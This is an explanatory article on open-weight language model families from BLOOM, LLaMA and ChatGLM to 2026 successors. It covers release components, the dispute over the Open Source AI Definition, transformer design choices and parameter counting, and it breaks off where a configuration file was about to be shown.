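# Open-weight and open-source large language model families: architecture, size, licences and reuse

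## What an open language model release contains

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text using a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the predictions are good. Some developers keep these numbers on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them as files that anyone can download, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model privately and change it. Since 2022, companies, universities and volunteer groups have released many open-weight models, ranging from half a billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Most belong to a family, which is a group of sizes or versions from one developer that share a name and a design lineage.

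### Three early families

BigScience released BLOOM in July 2022. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models, started this research collaboration with French language-technology researchers. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that more than 1,200 people registered as participants and that a French public grant supplied the computing time. The largest BLOOM model has 176 billion parameters and was trained on text in 46 natural and 13 programming languages, at a time when most large models were closed and mainly English. BigScience also made BLOOMZ, a version that follows instructions, but BLOOM has no direct successor.

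Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, wanted models that took little computing power to run, so they trained fairly small ones on more text than was usual. The 13-billion-parameter version ran on a single graphics processor (GPU) and beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, on most benchmarks. Later generations kept the name Llama, and then Meta moved on to Muse. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of model designs, lists an 816-billion-parameter Meta model of October 2026 under a "Muse Model License".

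The Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University developed ChatGLM. On 14 March 2023 they put a 130-billion-parameter chatbot online and published a much smaller model, ChatGLM-6B. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024) write in *ChatGLM* that the small model drew far more attention than they had expected. It has 6.2 billion parameters and works in Chinese and English. According to Zhipu AI's *ChatGLM-6B* model page, it needs only 6 GB of GPU memory once the user compresses each weight to four bits, so it can run on an ordinary gaming card. The line continues as the GLM series, which had reached GLM-5.4 by November 2026.

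### From a sentence to the next token

BLOOM and LLaMA are decoder-only transformers, as are nearly all the open-weight models that came after them. ChatGLM's predecessors, which learned by filling in blanks, used a variation on this design.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, single characters or bytes, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. BLOOM's vocabulary has 250,680 entries. If each word in a four-word input is one token, BLOOM receives four numbers. It looks up each number in a table to get the token's embedding, a list of 14,336 values. At this point, "over" has the same embedding in "over the hill" as in "game over".

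The four lists then pass through a stack of layers, 70 of them in the largest BLOOM. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. From each token's current list the layer computes three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of token *t* with the key of every token *s* up to and including *t*, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. In its basic form, with *d* the length of a key, the calculation is

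$$o_t=\sum_{s\le t}\alpha_{ts}\,v_s,\qquad \alpha_{ts}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}$$

The condition *s* ≤ *t* makes the model a decoder, because the computation for each token can use earlier tokens but not later ones. For example, the computation for "over" can use "lake" and "froze", but the computation for "lake" can't use "over". Each layer does this many times in parallel with different parameters. Each parallel copy is called an attention head, and BLOOM has 112 per layer.

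The second part, the feed-forward network, processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's list by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. Both parts add their output to the list they received, so each layer revises the description of each token rather than replacing it.

After the last layer the model uses the final list for "over" to compute a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. The word "in" might get a high one, "last" a lower one, "trombone" almost nothing. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole calculation again. Le Scao and colleagues write the probability of a complete text as the product of these single predictions:

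$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Every entry in the embedding table and the matrices is a parameter. The developer chooses the number of layers, the length of the lists and the number of heads before training starts, so these are not parameters in this sense.

### Pre-training and post-training

Training has two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text, and after every batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. BLOOM was pre-trained on 366 billion tokens and GLM-4 on about ten trillion. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, as if completing an exam paper.

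Post-training teaches the base model to respond to requests. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example requests with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score the model's responses, and further training favours the kind that scored well. Zeng and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning largely aligned GLM-4 with human preferences, while human feedback helped with remaining problems such as rejected requests, unsafe answers and sentences that mixed two languages. Post-training can use much less text than the original training. BigScience turned BLOOM into BLOOMZ with 13 billion tokens of tasks phrased as instructions, and performance levelled off after one to six billion.

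Since then, post-training has grown into a large undertaking. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the Chinese company's flagship model of October 2026 as a version of the earlier Kimi K3, post-trained with reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. The score on the company's internal test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. It therefore matters whether a developer publishes the base model, the post-trained model or both. The 2023 LLaMA models were base models, so post-training was left to outsiders, while BigScience published both stages.

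### The parts of a release

A release is a bundle of files and documents, and developers differ a good deal in how much of the bundle they hand over.

| Part | What it holds | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained value of every parameter | Run the model privately, examine its internals, train it further |
| Configuration file | Number of layers, list lengths, heads and similar settings | Rebuild the structure that the weights fit into |
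| Tokenizer | The vocabulary and the rules for cutting up text | Convert text to the token numbers the model learned on, and back |
| Inference code | The program that carries out the calculation | Run the model without reconstructing it from a paper; adapt it to other chips |
| Training code | The programs and settings for preparing data and training | Check how the developer built the model; repeat or vary the run |
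| Training data | The text itself, or a list of where to get it | Look for private, copyrighted or benchmark material; train a new model |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Copies of the weights saved during training | See when an ability appears; restart from an earlier point |
| Technical report | An account of the design, training and test results | Reuse the ideas in a different model |

The first four are needed together. Weights without the matching tokenizer are close to useless, because token number 5,000 stands for different text in each vocabulary. With all four, other companies can do the engineering needed to run the model. When Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, Huawei announced software support for running the model on its Ascend chips, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports.

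A downloaded model can also be hard to use. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps notes on model licences, puts the Kimi K3 files at 1.56 terabytes, far too large for any home computer to run. To reduce the engineering work, Moonshot also published fast attention routines, a library for communication between processors and tools for running agents at scale with K3, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

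Technical reports may have spread further than any single set of weights. ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* gives an example. The Chinese lab DeepSeek described its V3 model in detail in December 2024. Moonshot based Kimi K2 on that design, scaled it up to a trillion parameters and devised a new training algorithm when the larger run became unstable. Zhipu later adopted another DeepSeek idea, a form of attention that needs less computation, for GLM-5.

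Training code and data matter to fewer people, since hardly anyone can afford a full training run. BLOOM's final run used 384 GPUs for about three and a half months. But an outsider can search a dataset or read its filtering code on modest equipment, and some questions can't be answered any other way, such as whether a model solved a test problem or had already seen the solution.

### Open weights and open source

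In ordinary software, "open source" is understood to mean that the public gets the code programmers would edit, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. A language model has no exact counterpart to that code, because its weights come from training and can't be read the way a programmer reads a program.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition for software, published version 1.0 of an Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It demands four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make them real, a developer must provide three things:

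- the parameters;
- the complete code for preparing the data, training the system and running it;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The third item is disputed. A developer must describe all the training data and list which data is public or for sale and where to get it, but may withhold data that it cannot legally share. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* defends this exception by citing medical records and the many countries where the law permits training on a text but not redistributing it. It also argues that training data is not source code, because people who modify a trained model do not necessarily return to the data.

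Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, rejects the exception. He argues that the public cannot reproduce the scientific process behind a system without its training sets, and that OSI accepted the exception only because it wanted a definition that some existing system could meet. He would have preferred OSI to issue recommendations and wait, perhaps a decade, before adopting a definition. He is not sure, though, that freely licensed, fully public data is the only acceptable standard. Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, suggested calling systems without public training data "open weights" instead, and a reader commented that publishing weights is like publishing machine code.

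That comparison is only half right. Outsiders routinely modify published weights without the original data, which is hard to do with a compiled program, so current practice supports OSI's position on the freedom to modify. The critics have the better case on the freedom to study. OSI itself grants that training data is important for studying these systems, and even a careful description of a dataset does not let anyone check what is in it.

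Other critics doubted the project as a whole. In The New Stack's *The Open Source AI Definition* (2024), Amanda Brock of the industry body OpenUK compares AI to "cloud" and "mobile", product categories that nobody needed to define in this way. In *OSI AI*, Mitchell (2024) thought that the public dispute over training data had already disproved OSI's claim of consensus. Among the supporters, Open Future sees broad agreement at least on what the components are in *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness*, and adds that someone will have to check individual systems as well as licences. OSI has declined to check systems and reviews only legal documents.

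"Open-weight" means only that users can download the model's parameters, while "open-source" also implies code, information about the training data, and legal freedom. ByteByteGo notes that most models marketed as open source are only open-weight.

### Where actual releases fall

BLOOM comes close to meeting OSI's definition, but the licence on its weights forbids 13 kinds of use, and OSI requires that a model be usable for "any purpose". BigScience published the weights, the code, a detailed model card and a log of problems during training. After weighing licences, privacy risks and agreements with the original custodians, it concluded that it could redistribute 223 of the 498 datasets in its corpus, and it invited researchers to sign up to study the rest. Withholding such data does not necessarily break OSI's rules. When OSI's volunteers tested the definition on existing models, they judged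 that BLOOM would probably pass if its legal terms changed.

Meta released LLaMA's weights to researchers, along with code for running the models and a paper that lists the data sources and their proportions. It did not publish the assembled dataset or the training code. The next generation, Llama 2, failed when OSI's volunteers tested it.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is unusual in size but typical of large 2026 releases in what it provides. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November under its own licence. The licence for K3 had already required large businesses that sell access to models to make a separate agreement with the company. Willison credits Moonshot with consistently writing "open weight" and never "open source" in its K3 materials. A more permissive licence would not have made the model open source, because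 even weights under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software, do not meet OSI's definition if the developer withholds the training code and the data information.

A few developers publish nearly everything. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, both passed OSI's trial in 2024. With OLMo 3, in November 2025, the institute again released data, code and intermediate checkpoints alongside the weights. Marin, a project that began at Stanford and runs its experiments in public, has since developed a much larger open model. Its base model of November 2026 has 535 billion parameters, about three times as many as BLOOM.

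## The transformer layer in BLOOM, LLaMA, ChatGLM and their successors

BLOOM, LLaMA and ChatGLM all stack layers that have an attention part and a feed-forward part. They differ in most of the details, including their training objective, how they keep values in range and how they represent word order. LLaMA's choices became a common pattern. The largest models of 2026 keep much of it but have begun to change how they handle word order and how layers pass results to one another.

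### Training objective

BLOOM and LLaMA learn to predict the next token. If each word in "The lake froze over in January" is one token, the model predicts "lake" from "The", "froze" from "The lake" and so on, for a total of five predictions. A mask sets every attention weight on a later token to zero, so the model can compute all five in a single pass.

ChatGLM comes from a different tradition. Du, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *GLM*, wanted one model that could both write text and handle tasks such as classification, where it helps to read a sentence in both directions. Their method, autoregressive blank infilling, removes short stretches of text, or spans, and trains the model to write them back. Applied to the same sentence, it might remove "froze" and "in January":

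1. Part A of the input is the damaged text, "The lake ___ over ___". Each blank counts as one token, and attention within Part A runs in both directions.
2. Part B holds the missing spans in random order, for example "in January" and then "froze".
3. The model writes each span from left to right, using all of Part A and everything so far in Part B.

The model therefore predicts "in" from "The lake ___ over ___", then "January", then a marker that ends the span. When it reaches "froze", it can use "over" and "in January", which BLOOM could not use at that point. Training maximises

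$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j}\log p\big(s_{z_i,j}\mid x_{\text{corrupt}},\,s_{z_{<i}},\,s_{z_i,<j}\big)\right]$$

Here *z* is a random order of the *m* spans, *x*<sub>corrupt</sub> is Part A, and *s* with the subscripts *z<sub>i</sub>* and *j* is token *j* of the *i*-th span in that order. Du and colleagues drew span lengths averaging about three tokens and removed spans until at least 15% of the text was gone. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, their small model averaged 70.7, against 66.1 for a version of Google's BERT of the same size trained on the same text.

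GLM-130B, the model behind the first ChatGLM, was trained mostly with a form of this method closer to ordinary text prediction. In *GLM-130B*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) blanked out short spans in 30% of the training sequences. In the other 70%, they removed everything after a random point, so the model had to continue a text whose opening it could read in both directions. They also used 5% of the training tokens for tasks phrased as instructions. The model scored 80.2% on LAMBADA, which tests guessing the last word of a passage, and beat GPT-3 and Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. With attention restricted to one direction, it did about as well as GPT-3.

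BigScience compared such options before training BLOOM. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (Wang, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares three designs, each trained on 168 billion tokens with a roughly equal computing budget. The causal decoder works like BLOOM and LLaMA. The non-causal decoder reads the prompt in both directions and then writes from left to right, much like GLM-130B filling a long blank. The encoder-decoder has one stack of layers for reading and another for writing. After pre-training to continue text, with no further training, the causal decoder averaged 44.2% on a broad set of tasks, the non-causal decoder 43.5% and the encoder-decoder 39.9%. Guessing would score 32.9%.

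Some of the difference may come from the share of tokens in the text that provide a training signal. That share is 100% for next-token prediction, 50% on average for continuing from a random point, and 18% for the blank-filling objective in this study.

The ranking reversed once Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 13 billion tokens of varied tasks phrased as instructions. The encoder-decoder pre-trained on filling blanks now did best, and the non-causal decoder pre-trained the same way came second on the broad set of tasks. This seems to count against the causal design for chat models, which all now go through a great deal of post-training, although Wang and colleagues warn that their fine-tuned encoder-decoder may not suit open-ended writing, which is most of what a chat model does. BigScience chose the causal decoder. A trained causal decoder can still be turned into a non-causal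 one by changing the mask and keeping the same parameters, and in Wang and colleagues' test the converted model learned blank filling with 30% of the tokens that a fresh model needed.

The GLM series eventually did the same, although the change is hard to date. By June 2024 GLM-4 had most of LLaMA's components, but Zeng and colleagues still list a two-dimensional position scheme, kept to fit GLM's original design. The GLM models of 2026 are ordinary causal decoders.

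### Normalisation

The numbers in a token's list can grow as they pass through dozens of layers, and training may collapse if they grow too far. Normalisation rescales the list to a standard size. BLOOM uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the list's mean *μ* and divides by its standard deviation *σ*. LLaMA uses RMSNorm, which leaves the mean alone and divides by the root mean square. With *d* now standing for the length of the list,

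$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta,\qquad \text{RMSNorm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i}x_i^2}}$$

where *γ* and *β* are learned lists and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Before the learned adjustments, LayerNorm turns (2, 4, 6) into (−1.22, 0, 1.22) and RMSNorm turns it into (0.46, 0.93, 1.39). RMSNorm needs less arithmetic. The developers of *TinyLlama* (2024), a small model that copies LLaMA's layer, chose it for training efficiency.

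It also matters where the normalisation goes. If *F* is the attention or feed-forward part of a layer, the original transformer normalised after the addition and most later models normalise before *F*:

$$\text{after: } x'=\text{Norm}(x+F(x)),\qquad \text{before: } x'=x+F(\text{Norm}(x))$$

BLOOM and LLaMA both normalise before. Touvron and colleagues took the idea from GPT-3 and give training stability as the reason.

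BLOOM has an additional LayerNorm directly after the embedding table. Le Scao and colleagues added it because trial runs with 104 billion parameters had been unstable, and it made them considerably more stable. However, it lowered accuracy in BigScience's main series of architecture tests, reported in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The tests varied one component at a time in models with 1.3 billion parameters and averaged accuracy over 27 tasks, on which guessing scores 33.3%. The model reached 43.46% without the extra LayerNorm and 42.24% with it.

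BigScience accepted the loss to protect a training run it did not have the resources to repeat. The unstable trial runs stored numbers in float16, a 16-bit format whose range is too narrow for some large values. The final run used bfloat16, which covers the range of a 32-bit number at lower precision, and had only one spike in its training error. Le Scao and colleagues suggest that bfloat16 may have made the extra step unnecessary.

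GLM-130B stayed with float16. In Zeng, Liu and colleagues' experiments bfloat16 took about 15% more memory, and older GPUs did not support it, which would have limited who could use the model. More than 30 trial runs at around 100 billion parameters failed. Normalising before each part led to a crash early in training every time. So did "sandwich" normalisation in the end, which adds a second normalisation to the output of *F*. The team finally returned to normalising after the addition, using a variant called DeepNorm:

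$$x'=\text{LayerNorm}(\alpha x+F(x)),\qquad \alpha=\sqrt{2N}$$

With *N* = 70 layers, *α* is about 11.8, so the incoming list counts for almost twelve times as much as usual. The team also started several of the layer's matrices at small values, so each layer makes only slight changes early in training. They noticed that a collapse usually followed a sudden jump in the training signal reaching the embedding table, so they cut that signal to a tenth. The final run still diverged three times, and a further cut fixed it each time.

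BLOOM and LLaMA trained successfully with normalisation placed before each sublayer, whereas GLM-130B's training runs with that placement kept crashing. GLM-130B's use of float16 probably explains much of the difference, since BigScience's float16 trial runs were also unstable. GLM-4 replaced LayerNorm with RMSNorm, a change that Zeng and colleagues credit with improving performance.

Current models add further controls, such as QK-Norm, which normalises queries and keys before the model compares them. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes its use in a South Korean model with 688 billion parameters. QK-Norm addresses another of GLM-130B's problems, attention scores that outgrew the range of float16. If RMSNorm scales a query and a key with *d<sub>h</sub>* components each, both have a magnitude of √*d<sub>h</sub>* before the learned adjustment. Their dot product divided by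 √*d<sub>h</sub>* then can't exceed √*d<sub>h</sub>*, or about 11.3 for a typical 128 components.

A.X K2's predecessor also used a form of sandwich normalisation, which SK Telecom borrowed from Google's Gemma and early GLM-4 designs. A.X K2 replaces it with Gated Norm, which applies RMSNorm and then scales each entry by a learned gate computed from the input. In a trial on a 20-billion-parameter model, Gated Norm lowered the training error, and adding another normalisation after the feed-forward network brought no further gain. The gate slows training by about 5%. SK Telecom accepted this partly because the gate suppresses extreme values, which makes the finished model easier to compress to four bits per number.

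### The feed-forward network

BLOOM's feed-forward network is the classic one with two matrices. The first, *W*<sub>1</sub>, makes the token's list four times as long. The function between them is GELU, which leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. LLaMA uses SwiGLU, which makes two longer lists from the input and multiplies them entry by entry:

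$$\text{BLOOM: } W_2\,\text{GELU}(W_1x),\qquad \text{LLaMA: } W_2\big(\text{Swish}(W_1x)\odot Vx\big)$$

Swish(*z*) is *z*/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>), a curve much like GELU. The entries of *W*<sub>1</sub>*x* act as gates on the entries of *Vx*. If a gate entry is strongly negative, Swish makes it almost zero, which blocks the matching entry of *Vx*. If it is large and positive, Swish barely changes it, and the matching entry is multiplied by it.

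LLaMA uses a width of two thirds of 4*d* to offset the parameters added by its third matrix. BLOOM's two matrices connect lists of length *d* and 4*d*, so they hold 2 × *d* × 4*d* = 8*d*² parameters. Three matrices of width *w* hold 3*dw*. For the two designs to be the same size, 3*dw* must equal 8*d*², so *w* = 8*d*/3, or two thirds of 4*d*. In the smallest LLaMA, where *d* is 4,096, that comes to about 10,900 instead of 16,384.

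BigScience tested SwiGLU for BLOOM at 1.3 billion parameters, where it scored slightly higher than GELU (42.95% against 42.79%). The team still chose GELU because SwiGLU ran more slowly on their GPUs. Later measurements traced the slowdown to the feed-forward width, which was set at about two thirds of 4*d*. This came to 5,456, which is not a multiple of 32, the number of threads that an Nvidia GPU runs together. TinyLlama has the same *d* of 2,048 but rounds the width up to 5,632, which is a multiple of 32. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues ended up recommending SwiGLU for future models.

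GLM-130B had a gated feed-forward network before LLaMA did, with GELU in place of Swish. In a test with a 110-million-parameter model, the gated network lowered perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, from 22.95 to 22.31. GLM-4 switched to SwiGLU and widened the network to 10/3 of *d*, using parameters freed by a more compact form of attention.

Large models now usually split the feed-forward network into many parallel experts, but gating remains in use. *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes on the model by Diogenes and Oratis, lists another gated function, SiTU-GLU, inside K3's experts.

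### Word order

Attention takes a weighted average, which doesn't depend on the order of its inputs. Without information about position, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would give a query the same set of keys and values. The mask in a causal decoder provides some information about order, since later tokens can draw on more predecessors than earlier ones, but most developers also add an explicit position signal.

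BLOOM uses ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases". It subtracts a penalty from the score between the query of token *t* and the key of token *s*, in proportion to the distance between them:

$$\text{score}_{ts}=\frac{q_t\cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_h}}-m_i\,(t-s),\qquad m_i=2^{-8i/n}$$

The slope *m<sub>i</sub>* is fixed in advance and differs between the *n* attention heads, so together they cover a range of distances. With BLOOM's 112 heads, the formula gives the first head a slope of about 0.95. In that head, a token ten places back has 9.5 subtracted from its attention score, which cuts its weight by a factor of more than 10,000, so the head attends almost entirely to nearby tokens. In the last head, the slope is 0.004 and the same token keeps 96% of its weight.

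LLaMA uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. In two dimensions, for a query at position *m* and a key at position *n*,

$$R_m=\begin{pmatrix}\cos m\theta&-\sin m\theta\\ \sin m\theta&\cos m\theta\end{pmatrix},\qquad (R_mq)^\top(R_nk)=q^\top R_{n-m}\,k$$

The equation on the right shows that the two positions affect the score only through the distance between them. Suppose that the query and the key are both (1, 0) and that *θ* is 30 degrees. At positions 5 and 3, the query turns by 150 degrees and the key by 90, so the angle between them is 60 degrees and their dot product is 0.5. At positions 105 and 103, both turn further, but the angle and the dot product are the same. If they are one position apart, the dot product is 0.87.

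A real query has more than two numbers, so RoPE splits it into pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed, *θ<sub>i</sub>* = 10000<sup>−2(*i*−1)/*d<sub>h</sub>*</sup>. With LLaMA's 128 numbers per head, the first pair completes a rotation in roughly six tokens and the last in roughly 54,000. The fast pairs can distinguish neighbouring words, while the slow ones carry information about long distances.

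Blank infilling needed a scheme of its own. The original GLM gives each token two position numbers. The first is its place in the damaged text, which for a missing word is the place of its blank. The second counts within the span and is zero for everything in Part A:

| | The | lake | ___ | over | ___ | in | January | froze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the damaged text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
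| Place within the span | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The count within a span starts at the marker that opens it, so "in" and "froze" have number 2. The model looks up both numbers in learned tables and adds the results to the token's embedding. Because a blank occupies a single position however many words belong there, the model can't infer the length of the answer from the numbers. Du and colleagues wanted this because the length is usually unknown in real use.

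GLM-130B went back to one position number per token and used RoPE. Its developers had thought that RoPE could not handle two numbers, but weeks into training they found instructions for a two-dimensional version on the blog of RoPE's inventor. GLM-4 uses the two-dimensional version.

#### Why RoPE spread

BigScience's own tests pointed the other way. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 112 billion tokens with four position schemes:

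| Position scheme | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 41.23% |
| RoPE | 41.46% |
| Learned table | 41.71% |
| ALiBi | 43.70% |

The model with ALiBi also kept working on texts longer than those it had trained on, and the one with RoPE did not.

The GLM-130B team got the opposite result with a model of 110 million parameters, on which ALiBi reduced perplexity from 24.58 to 24.14 and RoPE reduced it to 22.95. The two studies differ in model size, training text and measure, but the difference in training objective may matter most. GLM reads Part A in both directions, so the mask there doesn't indicate word order, and ALiBi's distance penalty can't distinguish two words to the left from two words to the right, whereas RoPE's rotation can. This doesn't explain why RoPE also became dominant in causal decoders, where BigScience had found ALiBi better. Both studies tested models much smaller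 than the final ones. In the BLOOM paper, Le Scao and colleagues cite later research that found a marked change in behaviour above 6.7 billion parameters, and they question whether results at 1.3 billion carry over.

Longer texts probably did more to favour RoPE over ALiBi, the method BLOOM uses. BLOOM was trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. At that distance, even the gentlest of its 112 slopes subtracts 8 from the attention score, which cuts a token's weight by a factor of about 3,000. At 128,000 tokens it would subtract 500, and no realistic match between query and key could make up for that. A model with these slopes can therefore process a very long text without failing and still make almost no use of its distant parts. RoPE has no such built-in limit, and developers found ways to extend it to longer texts. GLM-4's developers reached 128,000 tokens, and a million in one version, by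 extending the position encoding and training further on long texts. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 at 128,000 tokens and doubles that length in use by rescaling the rotations.

RoPE also spread partly through imitation. Touvron and colleagues took it from the earlier GPT-Neo project without reporting a comparison of their own, and many developers then started from LLaMA. TinyLlama's developers follow LLaMA part by part and justify RoPE by its wide use, naming PaLM, Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. All of this evidence is indirect, because none of these teams compared the two schemes at full size.

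#### Models without position encoding

In the "None" row of BigScience's table, a model with no position signal came within half a point of the one with learned position embeddings, presumably because the attention mask supplied some position information. Developers have since built on this. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the recent trend was to use RoPE in layers that attend only to nearby tokens and no position encoding (NoPE) in layers that attend to the whole text. Kimi K3 uses NoPE in every layer, and Raschka knows of no earlier frontier model that did so.

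K3 can do without RoPE because other parts of the model supply information about word order. Of its 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention that processes tokens one after another and updates a fixed-size summary at each step, so the summary depends on the order of the tokens. According to SGLang, a project that makes software for running models, K3 gets position information implicitly from these updates. The other 24 layers use ordinary attention over the whole text. Nearly all of them come directly after three Kimi Delta Attention layers, so the lists they receive already contain some information about word order.

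### The path between layers

BLOOM, LLaMA and most of their successors rely on plain addition here. After *L* attention or feed-forward parts, a token's list is

$$h_L=e+\sum_{i=1}^{L}F_i\big(\text{Norm}(h_{i-1})\big)$$

where *e* is the token's embedding and also the starting list *h*<sub>0</sub>. BLOOM has 70 layers with two parts each, so the final list is a sum of 141 terms, all with a weight of one. The sum tends to grow with depth while each part contributes a smaller and smaller share of it. As *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts, the Kimi team calls this effect dilution. The GLM-130B team had already run into the growth and blamed it for some of their failed runs. A later layer also has no direct way to retrieve what, say, layer 12 produced, because that output has merged into the total.

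Kimi K3 replaces the sum with attention residuals, which apply the idea of attention to layers instead of words. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the calculation. The input to part *l* is a weighted average of the embedding *v*<sub>0</sub> and all earlier outputs *v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub> and so on:

$$a_l=\sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{l,i}\,v_i,\qquad \alpha_{l,i}=\frac{\exp\big(w_l^\top\,\text{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1}\exp\big(w_l^\top\,\text{RMSNorm}(v_j)\big)}$$

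The query *w<sub>l</sub>* is a learned list of numbers that stays the same for every token, but the weights vary because the outputs differ from token to token. If three earlier outputs score 2, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, whereas plain addition would count them equally. The normalisation keeps an output from getting a high weight just because its numbers are large. In the version that *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) describes, *w<sub>l</sub>* starts at zero, so the weights are equal at first and change during training.

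The drawback is that the model needs more memory to keep every earlier output available. To reduce this, Kimi groups layers into blocks and adds up the outputs within each block as before. A later layer then selects from the block totals and the running total of its own block. The base model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) does the same, with four transformer layers per block. Its developers calculate that a simple implementation of the full version, without blocks, would triple the memory needed for saved results during training.

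Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) presents attention residuals as one of the model's two main architectural changes, alongside Kimi Delta Attention. Raschka, citing the company's technical report, describes a small but consistent improvement in prediction error and test scores, for about 4% more computation in training and 2% more in inference. He also notes that most of K3's other new parts are meant to save computation, while attention residuals use more of it to improve the model. AliceAI's developers adopted the method within months, which is some evidence that it works outside Moonshot.

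DeepSeek V4 changes the same path in another way. Its hyper-connections widen it, so that each token has several parallel lists, or streams, instead of one. With the streams as the rows of a matrix *X*, one step has the form

$$X_{l+1}=A_lX_l+b_l\,F_l(c_l^\top X_l)$$

The list *c<sub>l</sub>* blends the streams into a single input for the attention or feed-forward part, *b<sub>l</sub>* distributes the output back over the streams, and *A<sub>l</sub>* mixes the streams. With one stream and all three set to one, this is plain addition again. Repeated mixing over many layers could make the numbers explode or vanish. DeepSeek's "manifold-constrained" version prevents this by keeping the entries of *A<sub>l</sub>* non-negative and making each row and column add up to one, so mixing redistributes values among the streams without changing their total.

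Raschka describes GLM-5.3-Flash, a 2026 model in the ChatGLM line, as combining a four-stream path of this kind with Kimi Delta Attention. Of the early families, ChatGLM started furthest from the common design, and this successor uses parts from both of its main Chinese competitors.

| Part | BLOOM (2022) | LLaMA (2023) | GLM-130B (2022), then GLM-4 (2024) | Examples from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
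| Training objective | Next token | Next token | Blank infilling with 5% instruction tasks; the series later moved to next-token prediction | Next token |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm before each part, and one after the embeddings | RMSNorm before each part | DeepNorm after each part, then RMSNorm | RMSNorm with Gated Norm and QK-Norm (A.X K2) |
| Feed-forward network | GELU, width 4*d* | SwiGLU, width 8*d*/3 | Gated GELU, width 8*d*/3, then SwiGLU, width 10*d*/3 | SiTU-GLU in the experts (Kimi K3) |
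| Word order | ALiBi | RoPE | RoPE, then two-dimensional RoPE | RoPE (A.X K2); NoPE (Kimi K3) |
| Path between layers | Plain addition | Plain addition | Addition with extra weight on the input, then plain addition | Attention residuals (Kimi K3); hyper-connections (DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.3-Flash) |

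## Parameter counts, depth and memory

Anyone who knows a model's layer design can calculate its parameter count from the configuration file. That count determines how much memory the weights need, which is the main limit on what hardware can run the model.

### Counting parameters

A matrix that turns a list of *a* numbers into a list of *b* numbers has *a* × *b* parameters. Attention in BLOOM, LLaMA and ChatGLM-6B uses four matrices per layer. Three compute the queries, keys and values for all heads at once, and the fourth merges the heads' results into one list. Each goes from length *d* to length *d*, so attention has 4*d*² parameters. The feed-forward network adds the 8*d*² of BLOOM's two matrices or the 3*df* of SwiGLU's three, where *f* is the width. For *L* layers and a vocabulary of *V* tokens, the total is

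$$N\approx L\,(4d^2+F)+c\,Vd,\qquad F=8d^2\ \text{or}\ 3df$$

The last term counts the parameters in the embedding table and in the output matrix, which is the same size and scores each token in the vocabulary. Some models use one matrix for both (*c* = 1) and others store two (*c* = 2).

A Hugging Face user, huggyllama, in *llama-65b / config.json*, gives all the inputs for the largest LLaMA, including the fact that it stores two separate matrices:

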